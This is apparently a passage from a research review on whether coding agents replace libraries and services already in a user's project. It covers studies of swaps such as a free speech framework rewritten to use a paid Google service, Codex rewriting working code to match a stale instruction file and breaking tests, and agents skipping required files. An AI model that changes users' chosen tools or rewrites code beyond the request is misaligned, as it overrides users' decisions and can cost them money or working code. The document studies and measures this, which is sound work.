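The models in those experiments answered a prompt once, whereas a coding agent can read the project and install what it chooses. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) tested Claude Code in February 2026 with Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They prepared four small new projects and asked for things such as a database, user logins or a way to put the program online, without naming any product. They wrote 100 prompts, with five phrasings for each of 20 categories. Because some categories didn't suit every project, they tested only 270 combinations of prompt and project. They ran each combination three times on each model, which produced 2,430 responses.

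Claude Code's most common choice was custom code. It wrote its own solution instead of adopting an outside product in 252 of the 2,073 responses with an identifiable choice (12%). GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's tests automatically, came next with 152. The comparison slightly favors custom code, which could appear in many categories, while GitHub Actions could appear in only one. Ong and Vikati reviewed 50 of the custom cases by hand and judged about 80% to be genuine. If that holds for the rest, the true number is closer to 200, still more than any other choice.

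Custom code was concentrated in a few jobs. It made up 69% of the identifiable choices for feature flags, which are switches that turn part of a program on for some users, and 48% of those for logins. But only 80 of the 135 feature-flag responses contained an identifiable choice, so custom code made up 41% of all responses in that category. Across the whole study, Claude Code asked a question or requested permission in most of the responses without a clear choice. Those are often good responses to a vague request, and a tester who drops them overstates how often the agent makes a choice.

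The method has other weaknesses. Ong and Vikati used Claude Code itself to read each response and name the main choice, and they warn that this could introduce bias. Many prompts asked what to use rather than telling the agent to build something, so the counts mix recommendations with actions. Schipper's approach of reading the choice from the finished source code avoids both problems. Ong and Vikati also benefit commercially if an agent's choices seem important to sales, because they published the study through Amplifying and present the results as "competitive intelligence" to companies that sell developer tools.

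### Whether custom code fits familiarity bias

An agent that writes its own login system instead of choosing a popular product may still be relying on familiar code. In this study, the agent's "custom" solutions for Python logins used two existing libraries, passlib and python-jose, in place of a login service. Developers have published a lot of similar code, so this pattern may also have been common in the training data.

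Other explanations have nothing to do with frequency. An outside service may need an account, a password and a monthly payment, none of which the agent can arrange alone. A small new project may need only a settings file to switch features on and off. The number of custom solutions and their concentration in certain jobs are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The outside products that Claude Code did choose are harder to explain by popularity alone. For managing the data behind a web page, its main recommendation was Zustand 57 times and never Redux, an older, long-established library that it mentioned in 23 responses. For tests in JavaScript projects, it picked Vitest 101 times and the older Jest 7 times, and for sending email it picked Resend 64 times and SendGrid 7 times. If familiarity bias means choosing the tools with the most public code, the older tools should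 have been picked more often.

The projects may explain part of this. In Twist and colleagues' database project, all eight models used SQLAlchemy, a library that connects Python programs to databases, in at least 99% of responses. In Ong and Vikati's Python project, Claude Code picked the newer SQLModel for 72% of its choices in that category. SQLModel's developers designed it to work with FastAPI and Pydantic, which the project already used, so the agent may have picked it to fit the existing code, as most users would want. The difference could also mean that newer models favor newer libraries.

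Ong and Vikati acknowledge that they cannot separate a tool's quality from its frequency in the training data. To do that, they would have needed figures on how often each tool appeared in the data and tasks that the competing tools handle equally well, and they had neither.

### What agreement between models can and cannot reveal

Another approach is to compare models with each other. Schipper measured how often pairs of his runs made the same choice, both within one model and between different models. If all models follow common programming practice, the two rates should be about equal. If a model has tendencies of its own, its runs should agree with each other more often than with other models' runs.

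Suppose model A picks requests in 90% of runs and httpx in 10%, while model B picks requests in 20% and httpx in 80%. Two runs of A agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and two runs of B agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). A run of A agrees with a run of B only 26% of the time (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8). If B had the same preferences as A, all three figures would be 82%.

Schipper made 266 runs with models that included GPT-6 Astra, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and found that each developer's models shared a recognisable style. Some habits were widespread, though. One task was to build a small service for storing bookmarks, each with an address, a title and optional tags. In 69 of 83 runs, the agent added a creation-time field that the prompt had not requested. Two of the newest GPT models kept to the requested fields, so even a common habit can disappear from one model to the next.

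High agreement between models would not prove that they are copying the most common choice. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 44 models to pick any word, and 41% of the time they chose "serendipity", which is far from the most frequent word in English. Models can evidently converge for reasons other than frequency, such as similar later training, and the same could happen when they choose libraries.

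### Why a default is not an override

An open-choice test cannot show that an agent has overridden anyone, because the test includes no user or project choice to override. A tester also can't infer how often a model overrides such choices from how often it picks a tool in an empty folder. A model that always starts with requests might keep httpx in a project that already uses it throughout, because the existing code makes another httpx call more probable. Another model might start with httpx half the time and still replace it in established projects. Twist and colleagues expect established repositories to reduce the biases they found, citing the small number of dependencies that agents add in pull requests.

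The test helps a tester decide which tools to examine further. Ten runs in an empty folder might show that a model nearly always picks requests for downloads, SQLAlchemy for databases and Flask for web servers. The tester can then build projects around httpx, Polars or FastAPI, where the user's choice differs from the model's default, and see which one the model uses when given an ordinary task.

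## Testing whether a model replaces what the user already uses

Models sometimes replace a tool that the user's code already uses. In the main published test, they did so in about one response in fifty. That test used 2024 models that were not running as agents, and each prompt contained a single piece of code with no project around it. Newer studies have tested coding agents in existing projects, but they measured related behaviour and did not count library replacements.

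### The speech program and the test that followed

*The Invisible Hand* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the incident that led to the research. One of the researchers was writing a Python program at work to control lights and heating by voice. The program used Dragonfly, an open-source framework that works with speech recognisers the researcher's organisation could already use for free. A few lines were missing, so the researcher asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to debug the code. The model rewrote the program to use Google Speech Recognition, which charges for use. Given the same prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo added the missing lines and kept Dragonfly.

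To see how often this happens, the team collected 30 kinds of job that usually rely on outside software, such as translation, payments and drawing charts, and divided them into 145 specific requirements. For each kind of job they found at least five services or libraries from different providers. GPT-4o then wrote starting code for each one. The team used this code in five tasks:

- fixing a bug
- translating the program into Java
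- adding unit tests, which check small parts of a program
- adding a feature
- removing dead code, meaning lines that do nothing useful

A sixth task supplied no code and let the model choose the service. Of the 17,014 prompts in total, all but 145 contained code that already used a particular service. The seven models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o (OpenAI), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic), Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google), Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), Qwen-Plus (Alibaba) and DeepSeek-V2.5 (DeepSeek). Each model answered the prompts without code 20 times each and the others five times each.

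For the open prompts, the team measured how unevenly a model spread its choices with the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. With *n* providers ranked from least to most used, and *x*ᵢ as the number of times the model used provider *i*, the index is

G = Σ(2*i* − *n* − 1)*x*ᵢ / (*n* Σ*x*ᵢ)

G is 0 if a model uses five providers equally, and 0.76 if it uses one of them 18 times, another twice and the rest never. The median across models and jobs was 0.80. DeepSeek-V2.5 reached 0.94 for speech recognition, with Google's services in 98.6% of its responses. The highest possible G for *n* providers is (*n* − 1)/*n*, not 1 as the paper states, so the maximum is 0.8 for five providers and 0.95 for twenty. A score of 0.80 therefore means that the model used only one provider if the job has five, but that its use was less concentrated if the job has twenty.

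For the prompts with existing code, Zhang and colleagues calculated the modification ratio, the share of responses in which a model replaces the service or library in the user's code with another. The overall ratio was 2.0%, or 11,582 of 571,057 responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest ratio at 3.9%, while DeepSeek-V2.5 and Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest at 1.4%.

The task mattered more than the model. Translation and debugging produced the most replacements, and in both the models often restructured the user's code. When the task was to add tests or a feature, the ratio was only 0.3%. Adding a retry to the weather program belongs in this group. The ratio also ranged from 0.1% for managing containers (packaged programs that run on a server) to 12.1% for drawing charts, where models sometimes swapped a paid service for a simpler Python library.

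A small replacement rate per response can still add up. Suppose an agent makes 50 edits to a project, and each has an independent 2% chance of replacing something the user already uses. The chance of at least one replacement is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the chance per edit were 0.3%, it would be 14%.

However, real edits are not independent, and the risk depends heavily on what the user has chosen. Models replaced 16% of the services from Vercel, a web-hosting company, but none from Twilio, which handles phone calls and messages, in more than 4,000 responses. At Vercel's rate, ten independent edits would carry an 83% chance of at least one replacement, while a Twilio user might never see one.

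### Whether the replacements were overrides

The 2% figure counts changes of service, some of which may have been reasonable or even necessary. Translations into Java are the most doubtful cases. Zhang and colleagues checked that the services in the starting code also support Java, so a model could in principle have kept them. But a Java program needs different surrounding software from a Python one. In the translation task, Apache supplied the replacement in 13.0% of cases and Spring in 10.7%, close to Google's 13.8%. Apache and Spring are both well-known sources of general Java software, and a competent human translator might have used them too.

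Some of the published examples are also less clear than the speech program. In one, the user asked GPT-4o to remove dead code from a program that shrinks image files. The program sent each picture to Google's vision service, used a colour score from the reply as its compression setting, and then compressed the picture with the Python Imaging Library, which it had not imported. GPT-4o deleted the call to Google and imported the library. The team counts this as replacing Google's service, although the Python library was already doing the compression.

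In another example, a program used Microsoft's Azure to read text aloud, and the user wanted to add live translation. GPT-3.5 Turbo returned a translation function that used Google Cloud and had no text-to-speech. The user would have two cloud providers if they added this function to the old code, or lose text-to-speech if they replaced the old code with it.

Oddities like these are likely when a model writes the starting code and nobody runs it. GPT-4o checked that each program used the intended service, but the team did not test whether the programs worked. If a program called its service incorrectly, a model that switched to a different service may have been trying to fix the program. The labels were based on library names and web addresses in the code, so they don't show whether the model told the user about the change. The labelling seems sound, since two members of the team reviewed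 10,000 cases and reported no errors.

It is easier to show that models replace a user's tools than to show that familiarity is the reason. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between models' replacements and what they chose when the choice was open. A correlation would be expected if models were simply moving users to their own favourites. In jobs that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all support, most of the models favoured Amazon when the choice was open, but Amazon supplied only 2.1% of all replacements, compared with 14.9% for Google. The rest came from a wide range of other providers.

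Popularity among users doesn't explain the pattern well either. Azure had 23% of the cloud market in a report the team cites, yet it appeared in only 2% of the code that models wrote for cloud hosting. Models also replaced Microsoft's services more often than any other provider's. These made up 11.5% of all replacements, but Microsoft has services for 18 of the 30 kinds of job, so models had many chances to replace them.

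Some replacements may occur because models favor their own makers' services. Google's share of replacements was highest for Gemini 1.5 Flash. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested for this preference on new projects. It compared ten models from companies that sell services, or have close ties to a company that does, with three models that had no such connection. The commercial link raised the use of the related services by up to 18.8 percentage points in single responses and up to 39.2 points in agent runs. A tester who sees Gemini switch a user to a Google service therefore can't assume the reason is how often that service appears in the training data.

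### Whether users notice

Zhang and colleagues also showed prompts and responses with replaced code to 50 people with at least two years of experience in research or software development. Participants voted on whether each response was an acceptable answer to its prompt, and 87% of the votes were "acceptable". They report this as 87% of participants being unable to directly notice the change, but some who voted "acceptable" may have noticed the new service and not minded.

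When the team then showed participants the Dragonfly case and pointed out the change, 66% considered it unnecessary, 60% thought it undermined the user's right to choose, and 46% said it made the experience worse. Acceptance in the first part is therefore poor evidence that users agree with such changes. But the Dragonfly case is unusually bad because it replaced a free tool with a paid service. Opinions might be milder about a switch from httpx to requests.

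### Prompts that reduced replacement and prompts that raised it

The team tested several additions to the prompt on a smaller set of 200 prompts with code. For each task, they aimed for 20 prompts that had triggered replacements and 20 that had not. Without any addition, the models replaced the service in 25% to 39% of responses. These rates are far above 2% because the team deliberately chose about half the prompts from those that had triggered replacements, so the rates do not describe ordinary use.

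| Instruction added to the prompt | Modification ratio, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| None | 29.9% |
| Use the named service from the named provider | 10.0% |
| Do not change the service in the code | 19.9% |
| Think step by step | 26.8% |
| Treat groups equally and avoid stereotypes | 41.3% |
| Answer from a fair and objective perspective | 43.6% |
| Answer quickly | 43.7% |

Naming the service worked best. It reduced replacement by about 20 percentage points on average, and every model improved. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest relative drop, from 25.3% to 3.3%. A general instruction to leave the service alone reduced replacement by about half as much, and neither approach eliminated it.

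Asking for fairness raised the ratio by 11 to 14 points, and asking for a quick answer had the same effect. The models may have taken "fair" to mean giving other providers a turn, but that wouldn't explain the effect of asking for a quick answer. The experiment doesn't show what these prompts had in common.

The 20-point drop was measured on prompts selected because they led to replacements, so it can't be subtracted from an ordinary rate of 2%. The proportional drop carries over a little better. Naming the service removed about two thirds of the replacements, which would bring 2% down to roughly 0.7% if the same proportion held for ordinary prompts. Even that may be optimistic, because if the 29.9% baseline reuses the responses that were used to select the prompts, some of those prompts would have produced fewer replacements on a second run even without naming the service.

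### What pull requests from agents reveal

Pull requests show what agents do when they have access to a whole project. Twist and Zhang found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent-written pull requests added a dependency, but 29.5% added at least one import. These imports included 3,988 distinct outside libraries, a much wider range than models use in open-choice tests. The obvious explanation is that the 1,832 repositories already used many different libraries.

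The dependency figure ranges from 6.1% of pull requests in C# to 0.1% in TypeScript, with Python at 2.8% and Go at 0.2%. A few pull requests that set up new projects account for much of the variety in what agents added. Twist and Zhang point out that agents have trouble installing packages, so a low rate may partly reflect that difficulty rather than respect for the project's choices.

The 1.3% figure is less certain than it looks. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) analysed the same collection of pull requests in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* and found 53,277 dependency changes by agents. Of these, 45% were additions, or about 24,000, compared with 2,128 in Twist and Zhang's count. Singla and colleagues included more languages and about a quarter more pull requests, but that is unlikely to explain an elevenfold gap. Both teams searched the files with text patterns,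 which can miss additions or mistake other edits for them. The TypeScript figure is the most suspicious, because agents imported an outside library in 38% of the 7,480 TypeScript pull requests but were counted as adding a dependency in only nine.

Even a perfect count of additions would miss cases where an agent replaces httpx with a library the project already has installed or with a module that comes with Python. The collection also contains only submitted work, so it excludes any replacement that a user noticed and reversed before submission.

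Twist and Zhang had no human baseline, but Singla and colleagues supply a partial one. Human pull requests averaged 9.6 dependency changes and agents' averaged 1.6, so agents were not changing dependencies more often than people. But the two groups may have been doing different work, as the team acknowledges, and a few large pull requests can raise an average considerably. The data also can't show whether an addition was necessary. A better method would be to find pull requests that replace one library with another that does the same job, and then check whether anyone had requested the change.

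### Newer tests on existing projects

Researchers have tested much newer agents for other kinds of unrequested changes. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 successful runs of GitHub's command-line agent with 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They divided each run's final change into blocks of neighbouring lines, reverted one block at a time, and reran the project's tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

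On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 repair tasks from Python projects, an average of 11% of an agent's code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% for the human developers who had solved the same problems. On longer tasks in five languages, the figures were about 20% and 21%. Agents left no more unneeded code than people did by this measure, although three Gemini Flash models left more than the developers on the repair tasks. The developers did better by 4.5 points on a stricter check, which also compared how the program behaved with and without each block.

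This method could easily overlook a change of library. Suppose an agent replaces httpx with requests in both an import and a call. If the tester restores only the original import or only the original call, the call fails because it uses a library that the file doesn't import. Each edit therefore looks necessary, even though the tests would pass if the tester reversed both. To detect replacements, a tester has to reverse all the edits that belong to one library at once.

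*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports a clearer case of agents rewriting working code. In October 2026, Xu and Wu tested Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol on 40 small Python projects in which the user wanted only a new feature. Each project's context file required one convention, while the code consistently used another. For example, the file might require messages to go through Python's `print` function when every existing module used Python's logging system.

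Codex went beyond the feature and rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, removing a median of 198 lines. The project's original tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs when the researchers restored them. Claude Code never rewrote existing code, though its new code also usually followed the file.

Familiarity bias can't explain the overall pattern. The context file specified `print` in some projects and logging in others, and every other pair of conventions was reversed in the same way, so a general preference for either convention would have cancelled out. The agents were following a written instruction that was out of date. A tester who finds that an agent has replaced a tool should therefore read the context file before attributing the change to training data.

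Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, tested whether agents follow a project's conventions when only the existing code shows them. In one test, the existing code followed the better of two practices, such as storing money in whole cents to avoid rounding errors. Agents followed the same practice in new code in only 33% of decisions, compared with 100% when a written standard also specified it. Existing code alone can therefore be a weak guide for an agent, but this test doesn't show whether agents departed from it because the other practice was more popular. Determining that would require repeating the test with existing code that follows the other practice.

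The same team came closer to isolating the effect of familiarity by renaming parts of a well-known library. Models used the new names correctly 30% of the time when five names were changed, and only 18% when ten were changed. They often went back to the original names or mixed old and new in a single file. The renamed parts worked the same as before, so the models' memory of the original names is the likely cause. The test still differs from replacing a library, because a wrong name usually breaks the program at once, while a call to requests in an httpx project may run without error.

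There is also some evidence that code already in a project can make an agent stick with an earlier choice. Catal and colleagues had an agent write ten files for a new project. When the first file used a service from the model's own maker or its partner, unrelated later files used that company's services up to 90.3% of the time. But the agent had chosen the first service itself, so it might have chosen the same company again regardless of the existing code. A tester could check this by writing the first file with a rival's service and seeing whether the agent uses that rival's services in later files.

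### A paired test with common and rare libraries

None of these studies compares how often a current agent replaces a popular library with how often it replaces a rare one. That comparison needs paired copies of each project, like the httpx and requests versions of the weather program. Singla and colleagues have proposed a similar design, in which a dependency is present in one copy of a project and absent from the other. Their design would show whether agents reuse what is available, but a test for familiarity bias needs a working library in both copies, a common one in the first and a rare one in the second.

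Before running the agent, the tester should confirm that both copies pass the same tests and that either library can do the new task without workarounds. The task should be ordinary, such as adding a retry, and the prompt should not name a library. The two copies should also have matching context files and installed packages, apart from the library itself. The tester then gives the agent a fresh copy for every run and classifies the result from the finished code.

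| What the agent did in the httpx copy | Override? |
|---|---|
| Wrote the new code with httpx | No |
| Changed existing httpx calls to requests | Yes |
| Left the old calls alone but used requests for the new code | Yes |
| Used a module that comes with Python for the new code | Yes |
| Asked a question or stopped without an edit | No, but report the number |

A tester who looked only for deleted httpx calls would miss the third and fourth results, and one who looked only at the dependency list would miss the fourth. Singla and colleagues plan to give credit for reuse only when the library runs during the tests, which is sensible because an agent can leave `import httpx` at the top of a file and never use it.

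Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester runs 200 tasks in each copy. The agent overrides the popular library in 6 tasks (3%) and the rare one in 22 (11%), a difference of 8 percentage points. Treating the two groups as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.03 × 0.97/200 + 0.11 × 0.89/200) ≈ 0.025

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 3 to 13 points. Chance alone therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, but its true size could be small or quite large.

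Because the same 200 tasks appear in both copies, the tester can narrow the interval by comparing results task by task. If all six tasks that caused an override with the popular library also caused one with the rare library, the results differ on only 16 tasks, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points. If none of the six did, comparing task by task would not narrow the interval.

Comparing rates as low as those in Zhang and colleagues' test takes far more runs. A tester would need roughly 1,100 tasks per copy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 2% and 4%. The tasks should all be different and cover many pairs of libraries. The tester should calculate the interval by resampling whole pairs, much as Xu and Wu resampled whole projects.

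An 8-point difference across many pairs would be good evidence that overrides depend on a library's popularity. But a rare library often has thinner documentation too, and the agent may switch because its first attempt with that library failed. The tester should keep full session logs, including abandoned attempts, to distinguish these cases from those in which the agent never tried the local library.

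## Finding the cause of a replacement

If an agent replaces httpx with requests far more often than it does the reverse, familiarity bias is the obvious suspect. But at least six causes can produce that pattern, alone or together:

- The model saw requests more often in training.
- The model's knowledge of httpx is out of date, so its httpx code fails on the installed version.
- The model's developer favoured certain tools, through the data it selected or through post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves.
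- The model is less skilled with httpx and switches when its first attempts fail.
- The agent never opened a file that uses httpx.
- The harness pushes the agent towards requests through its instructions or tools.

The remedy depends on the cause. Better documentation may help a model with outdated knowledge, for example, but it won't help an agent that never opens the project's files.

### How training and the prompt compete

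A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between what a model learned in training and what it reads in its prompt or files. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a model that learned that Andy Jassy runs Amazon Web Services and then reads that Matt Garman took over in June 2024. In the weather project, the model favours requests because of its training, but the file being repaired uses httpx.

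An idealised calculation with invented figures shows how the two influences combine. The odds of httpx are the probability that the model writes httpx divided by the probability that it writes requests. Suppose training sets these odds at 1 to 99, and each visible use of httpx multiplies them by 5.

| Visible uses of httpx | Odds of httpx against requests | Probability of httpx |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
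| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% |
| 4 | 625 to 99 | 86% |

After three uses of httpx, the model would choose it more often than not, but would still write requests 44% of the time. The change is abrupt, since the first use adds about 4 percentage points and the third about 36. A tester whose projects each contain one httpx call could therefore see an override in nearly every run, while another tester using the same model on projects with five calls would see almost none.

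With logarithms, the multiplication becomes a sum, where *N* is the number of visible uses:

log(odds) = log(1/99) + *N* × log 5

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found that a similar formula predicts how a model's answers shift as its prompt includes more examples. The main difference is that the evidence grows with *N*^(1−α) instead of *N*, so each additional example adds less evidence. If α were 0.5, the weather project would need nine visible uses to reach 125 to 99.

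The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on settings the team had left out of the fitting. But the team worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and with yes-or-no questions about personality. Code is messier than those questions, because ten calls copied from one another are hardly ten separate pieces of evidence, and one written rule may outweigh them all, as the results from Mohammadi and colleagues suggest.

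### Outdated knowledge of a library

A knowledge conflict can also arise because a library has changed since the model was trained. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to functions in eight Python libraries, including NumPy and pandas. The libraries had deprecated or removed 45 of these functions, changed 128 and added 97. All the changes came out after December 2023. The researchers tested 11 models whose training data ended before then: GPT-4o mini and ten from the CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen families.

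Each prompt described one change and requested a short program that used the updated function. A second version also included the function's full documentation.

| Result | Description only | With full documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the change at least partly | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Ran, as a share of those that adopted it | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Adopted the change and ran, as a share of all outputs (approximate) | 32% | 62% |

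The paper's abstract gives 42.55% as a share of all the generated code, but the team ran only the programs that had adopted the change. The last row multiplies the first two to correct for this. Documentation nearly doubled the overall success rate, so missing information probably caused many of the failures.

Self-checking also helped. The team told the models to reason about the change first, then check their code for old functions and invented arguments and rewrite it if necessary. Among programs that adopted the change, the share that ran rose from 66.36% to about 73.9%, mostly because of the check.

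The remaining failures had several causes. In 195 outputs, the model still did not adopt the change. It ignored the update completely in 42.1% of these and used only the old function in another 16.4%. In one case, the prompt specified `numpy.unique_values`, which NumPy introduced in 2024, and GPT-4o mini wrote the older `numpy.unique` instead. This looks like familiarity bias. But another 781 outputs adopted the change and then failed to run, and 47.9% of those had errors unrelated to the update, such as faulty syntax. Weak programming explains those unrelated errors better than a knowledge conflict does.

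These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The tested models also answered each prompt without running their code. An agent that runs its code can read the error message and either correct a wrong argument or switch to a library it handles better.

A tester can check for outdated knowledge by asking the model for a function's signature, which lists the inputs the function accepts. *LibEvoBench* (2026) includes prompts of this kind that specify the library's version. If the prompt specifies the installed version of httpx and the model gives the signature from an older one, its knowledge is out of date. If the model gives the correct signature and still switches to the requests library, the cause is probably something else.

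### Detecting and steering a conflict inside the model

Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, looked for knowledge conflicts in the activations of Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The researchers had each model solve a Python problem and recorded which functions it used, then repeated the problem with an invented notice that one of those functions no longer existed.

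The 8-billion-parameter model used the "removed" function anyway in 82.6% of cases. When the notice also named a replacement, the share of responses that used only the old function fell to 52.2%. But 14.1% of responses switched to the new function and produced correct code, no higher than the share that had correctly avoided the old function when no replacement was named.

The notices were false, however, so a model that keeps using a basic Python function despite an unlikely claim is not necessarily making a mistake. The team's results on general knowledge are better evidence about the effect of frequency. The same model accepted a false capital city in 0.5% of cases and a false Olympic champion in 77%. Capitals probably appear much more often in training data than Olympic champions do, which fits the idea that frequent exposure to a fact makes a model less likely to accept a claim that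 contradicts it.

To detect a conflict, the team trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's activations as the response begins to predict whether the model will follow its training or the prompt. A probe trained on the questions about capitals and Olympic champions reached 80.65% accuracy on code, where guessing would give 50%. That result came from the best of the 8-billion-parameter model's 32 layers, and most of the others stayed near 50%, so it makes the method look more accurate than it generally was.

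Activation steering changes these numbers while the model is writing. The team took the average difference in activations between conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept the part that the probe relied on, and added or subtracted it. According to Bigelow and colleagues, steering works like a change in the starting odds, adding a constant to the log odds whatever the prompt contains. In the weather project, strong enough steering could therefore have the same effect as several visible uses of httpx.

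Steering had small effects on code. Steering towards the prompt succeeded in 6% to 24% of cases where the model had not already followed it, depending on the model and the problem set. The range was 1% to 9% when the team derived the steering from the general-knowledge questions. The 12.6% in the paper's abstract combines steering towards the prompt with steering towards the model's training, which worked better.

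The measure of success was also generous. If the prompt included a notice that a function was gone, any response that didn't use it counted as following the prompt, even if the code was broken. Steering requires access to the model's activations, so people who use Claude or GPT through a normal coding product can't apply it. The Llama 3 models date from 2024 and are much smaller than those behind today's leading agents, so it is too early to treat steering as a remedy.

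### Weaker skill with the rare library

A model may have current information about httpx and still use the library badly. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) tested how familiar three models were with two little-known libraries by having them write the libraries' exact function signatures without documentation. For one library, ndonnx, the best model was right on the first attempt only 0.22% of the time. A tester could run the same check on httpx and requests to see whether the model's knowledge differs between them.

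Documentation alone doesn't make up for a lack of practice. In *Learning from Execution* (2026), models had all the documentation they needed to write code with private libraries, but every model passed less than 60% of the tasks on its first attempt. The models called functions incorrectly, passed data between them in the wrong form, or chose a poor approach to the task. If an agent keeps replacing httpx after the tester supplies the documentation, weak skill is still a possible cause.

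A direct order is a better test of skill. The tester tells the agent to use httpx in one copy of the project and requests in the other, then compares how often the code passes the tests. If the pass rates are about equal, the agent probably didn't switch because it lacked skill with httpx. If the httpx code passes less often, the tester can check the session logs for abandoned attempts to use httpx.

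### Agents that act without reading the project

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how often agents overstep a task or skip necessary steps. It has about 7,400 tasks, largely from 115 real repositories. The paper tests GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three open-source harnesses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code. All four models date from 2025.

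Reading failures were the most common problem overall. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, compared each session log with a list of the files that the task required, and its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 96.5% of a sample. When the task was to write code, every combination of model and harness had a failure rate between 22% and 33%. The rates were much higher when the agent had to run or test an existing function:

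| Model | smolagents | OpenHands | Agno |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 61.5% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 90.0% | 74.0% | 95.5% |

GPT-5's rate nearly doubled between the best harness and the worst, so a result from one harness may not apply to another. The ranking of harnesses also varies by model, since Qwen did worse in smolagents than in OpenHands. The Agno figures need particular caution because GPT-5 failed to complete 98% of these tasks in that harness. The measure also counts cases where agents read more files than necessary, so it overstates how often agents read too little.

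The benchmark did not measure library replacement, but an agent that skips files can produce almost the same results as one with familiarity bias. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent fails to open the relevant files in 30% of runs. In those runs it uses `requests` 99% of the time, and in the others it always follows the project. It would then override the user in 29.7% of runs on the `httpx` copy and 0.3% on the `requests` copy. Familiarity explains why the agent chose `requests`, but the agent never rejected a library it had seen. Making it read the project would solve the problem without changing its preferences.

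An agent told to read files may still not read them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, rules that included an instruction to inspect relevant files reduced reading failures from 52% to 39% in smolagents, but only from 60% to 56% in OpenHands. When Do and colleagues had a second model choose rules and special reading and editing tools for each task, the rates fell to 21% in smolagents and 44% in OpenHands.

### How much frequency explains

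The most direct evidence that frequency matters comes from an experiment that changed it. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave models a choice of five interchangeable online services, each described in the prompt. They then trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text saturated with material about one service. The model had chosen that service 0.6% of the time. This rose to 12.2% after a third of the training, but only to 12.8% by the end.

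Exposure therefore changed the model's choices, but the model still chose the service less often than the 20% that an even split would give. The extra training was tiny compared with a model's original training, so a much larger difference in exposure might have a stronger effect. Across the seven models in the wider study, the best predictor of whether a service was chosen was how closely its description matched the request, but the features the team measured together explained less than 40% of the variation. Choosing from a list of described services also differs from writing an import line, where the model may have no descriptions.

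Azure is a possible counterexample. It accounted for 2% of the cloud-hosting code in the test by Zhang and colleagues, though it has 23% of the market. Amazon's share of the code, at more than 30%, was close to its 32% of the market. Market share can be a poor guide to what programmers use, but Azure's share was similar in a JetBrains survey of developers. AWSInsider's *AWS Swamps GCP Azure Among Developers in Ecosystem Report* (2025) reports that 22% of respondents used Azure, the same share as Google Cloud, while 43% used Amazon's service.

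The gap is evidence against popularity among users as an explanation, but weaker evidence against frequency in the training data, which nobody outside the models' developers could measure. Azure's customers may keep more of their code private, or write less of it in Python, the language the models used in this test. Either would make Azure rare in public Python code despite its many users. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that market share was only their best substitute for the real training data.

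The influence of model developers' own interests is easier to separate from that of general popularity, because unaffiliated models should favor a popular service too. Catal and colleagues found that, in single responses, six of the ten models with commercial ties favored the related services at a higher rate than unaffiliated models did, by a statistically significant margin.

In agent runs, listing the alternatives in the prompt reduced the preference of Amazon's Nova Pro from 51.0 to 10.6 percentage points but raised that of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 13.1 to 19.6. The team warns that none of this is evidence of intent. A company may just have more documentation and sample code for its own services to train on. Neither httpx nor requests belongs to a major model developer, so this cause matters more for cloud services than for the weather project.

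### A diagnostic sequence

To find the cause, the tester should start each step from the same project and tasks and change only one thing. At every step, the tester measures the share of runs in which the agent replaces the project's library.

1. **Reverse the popularity.** Run the paired test on copies built on httpx and requests. If the agent mostly replaces httpx, familiarity bias is possible, but so are weak skill, outdated knowledge and a failure to read.

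2. **Rename the library.** In the requests copy, give requests an invented name throughout the project, but keep the real one available to install. The software works exactly as before, so if the agent now replaces it with the real requests, the familiar name was probably protecting it. No change would not rule out familiarity, because the model may recognise the library from its functions. In the experiments by Blankenstein and colleagues, scrambling the services' descriptions changed models' choices more than scrambling their names, so the tester should also remove identifying text from the documentation.

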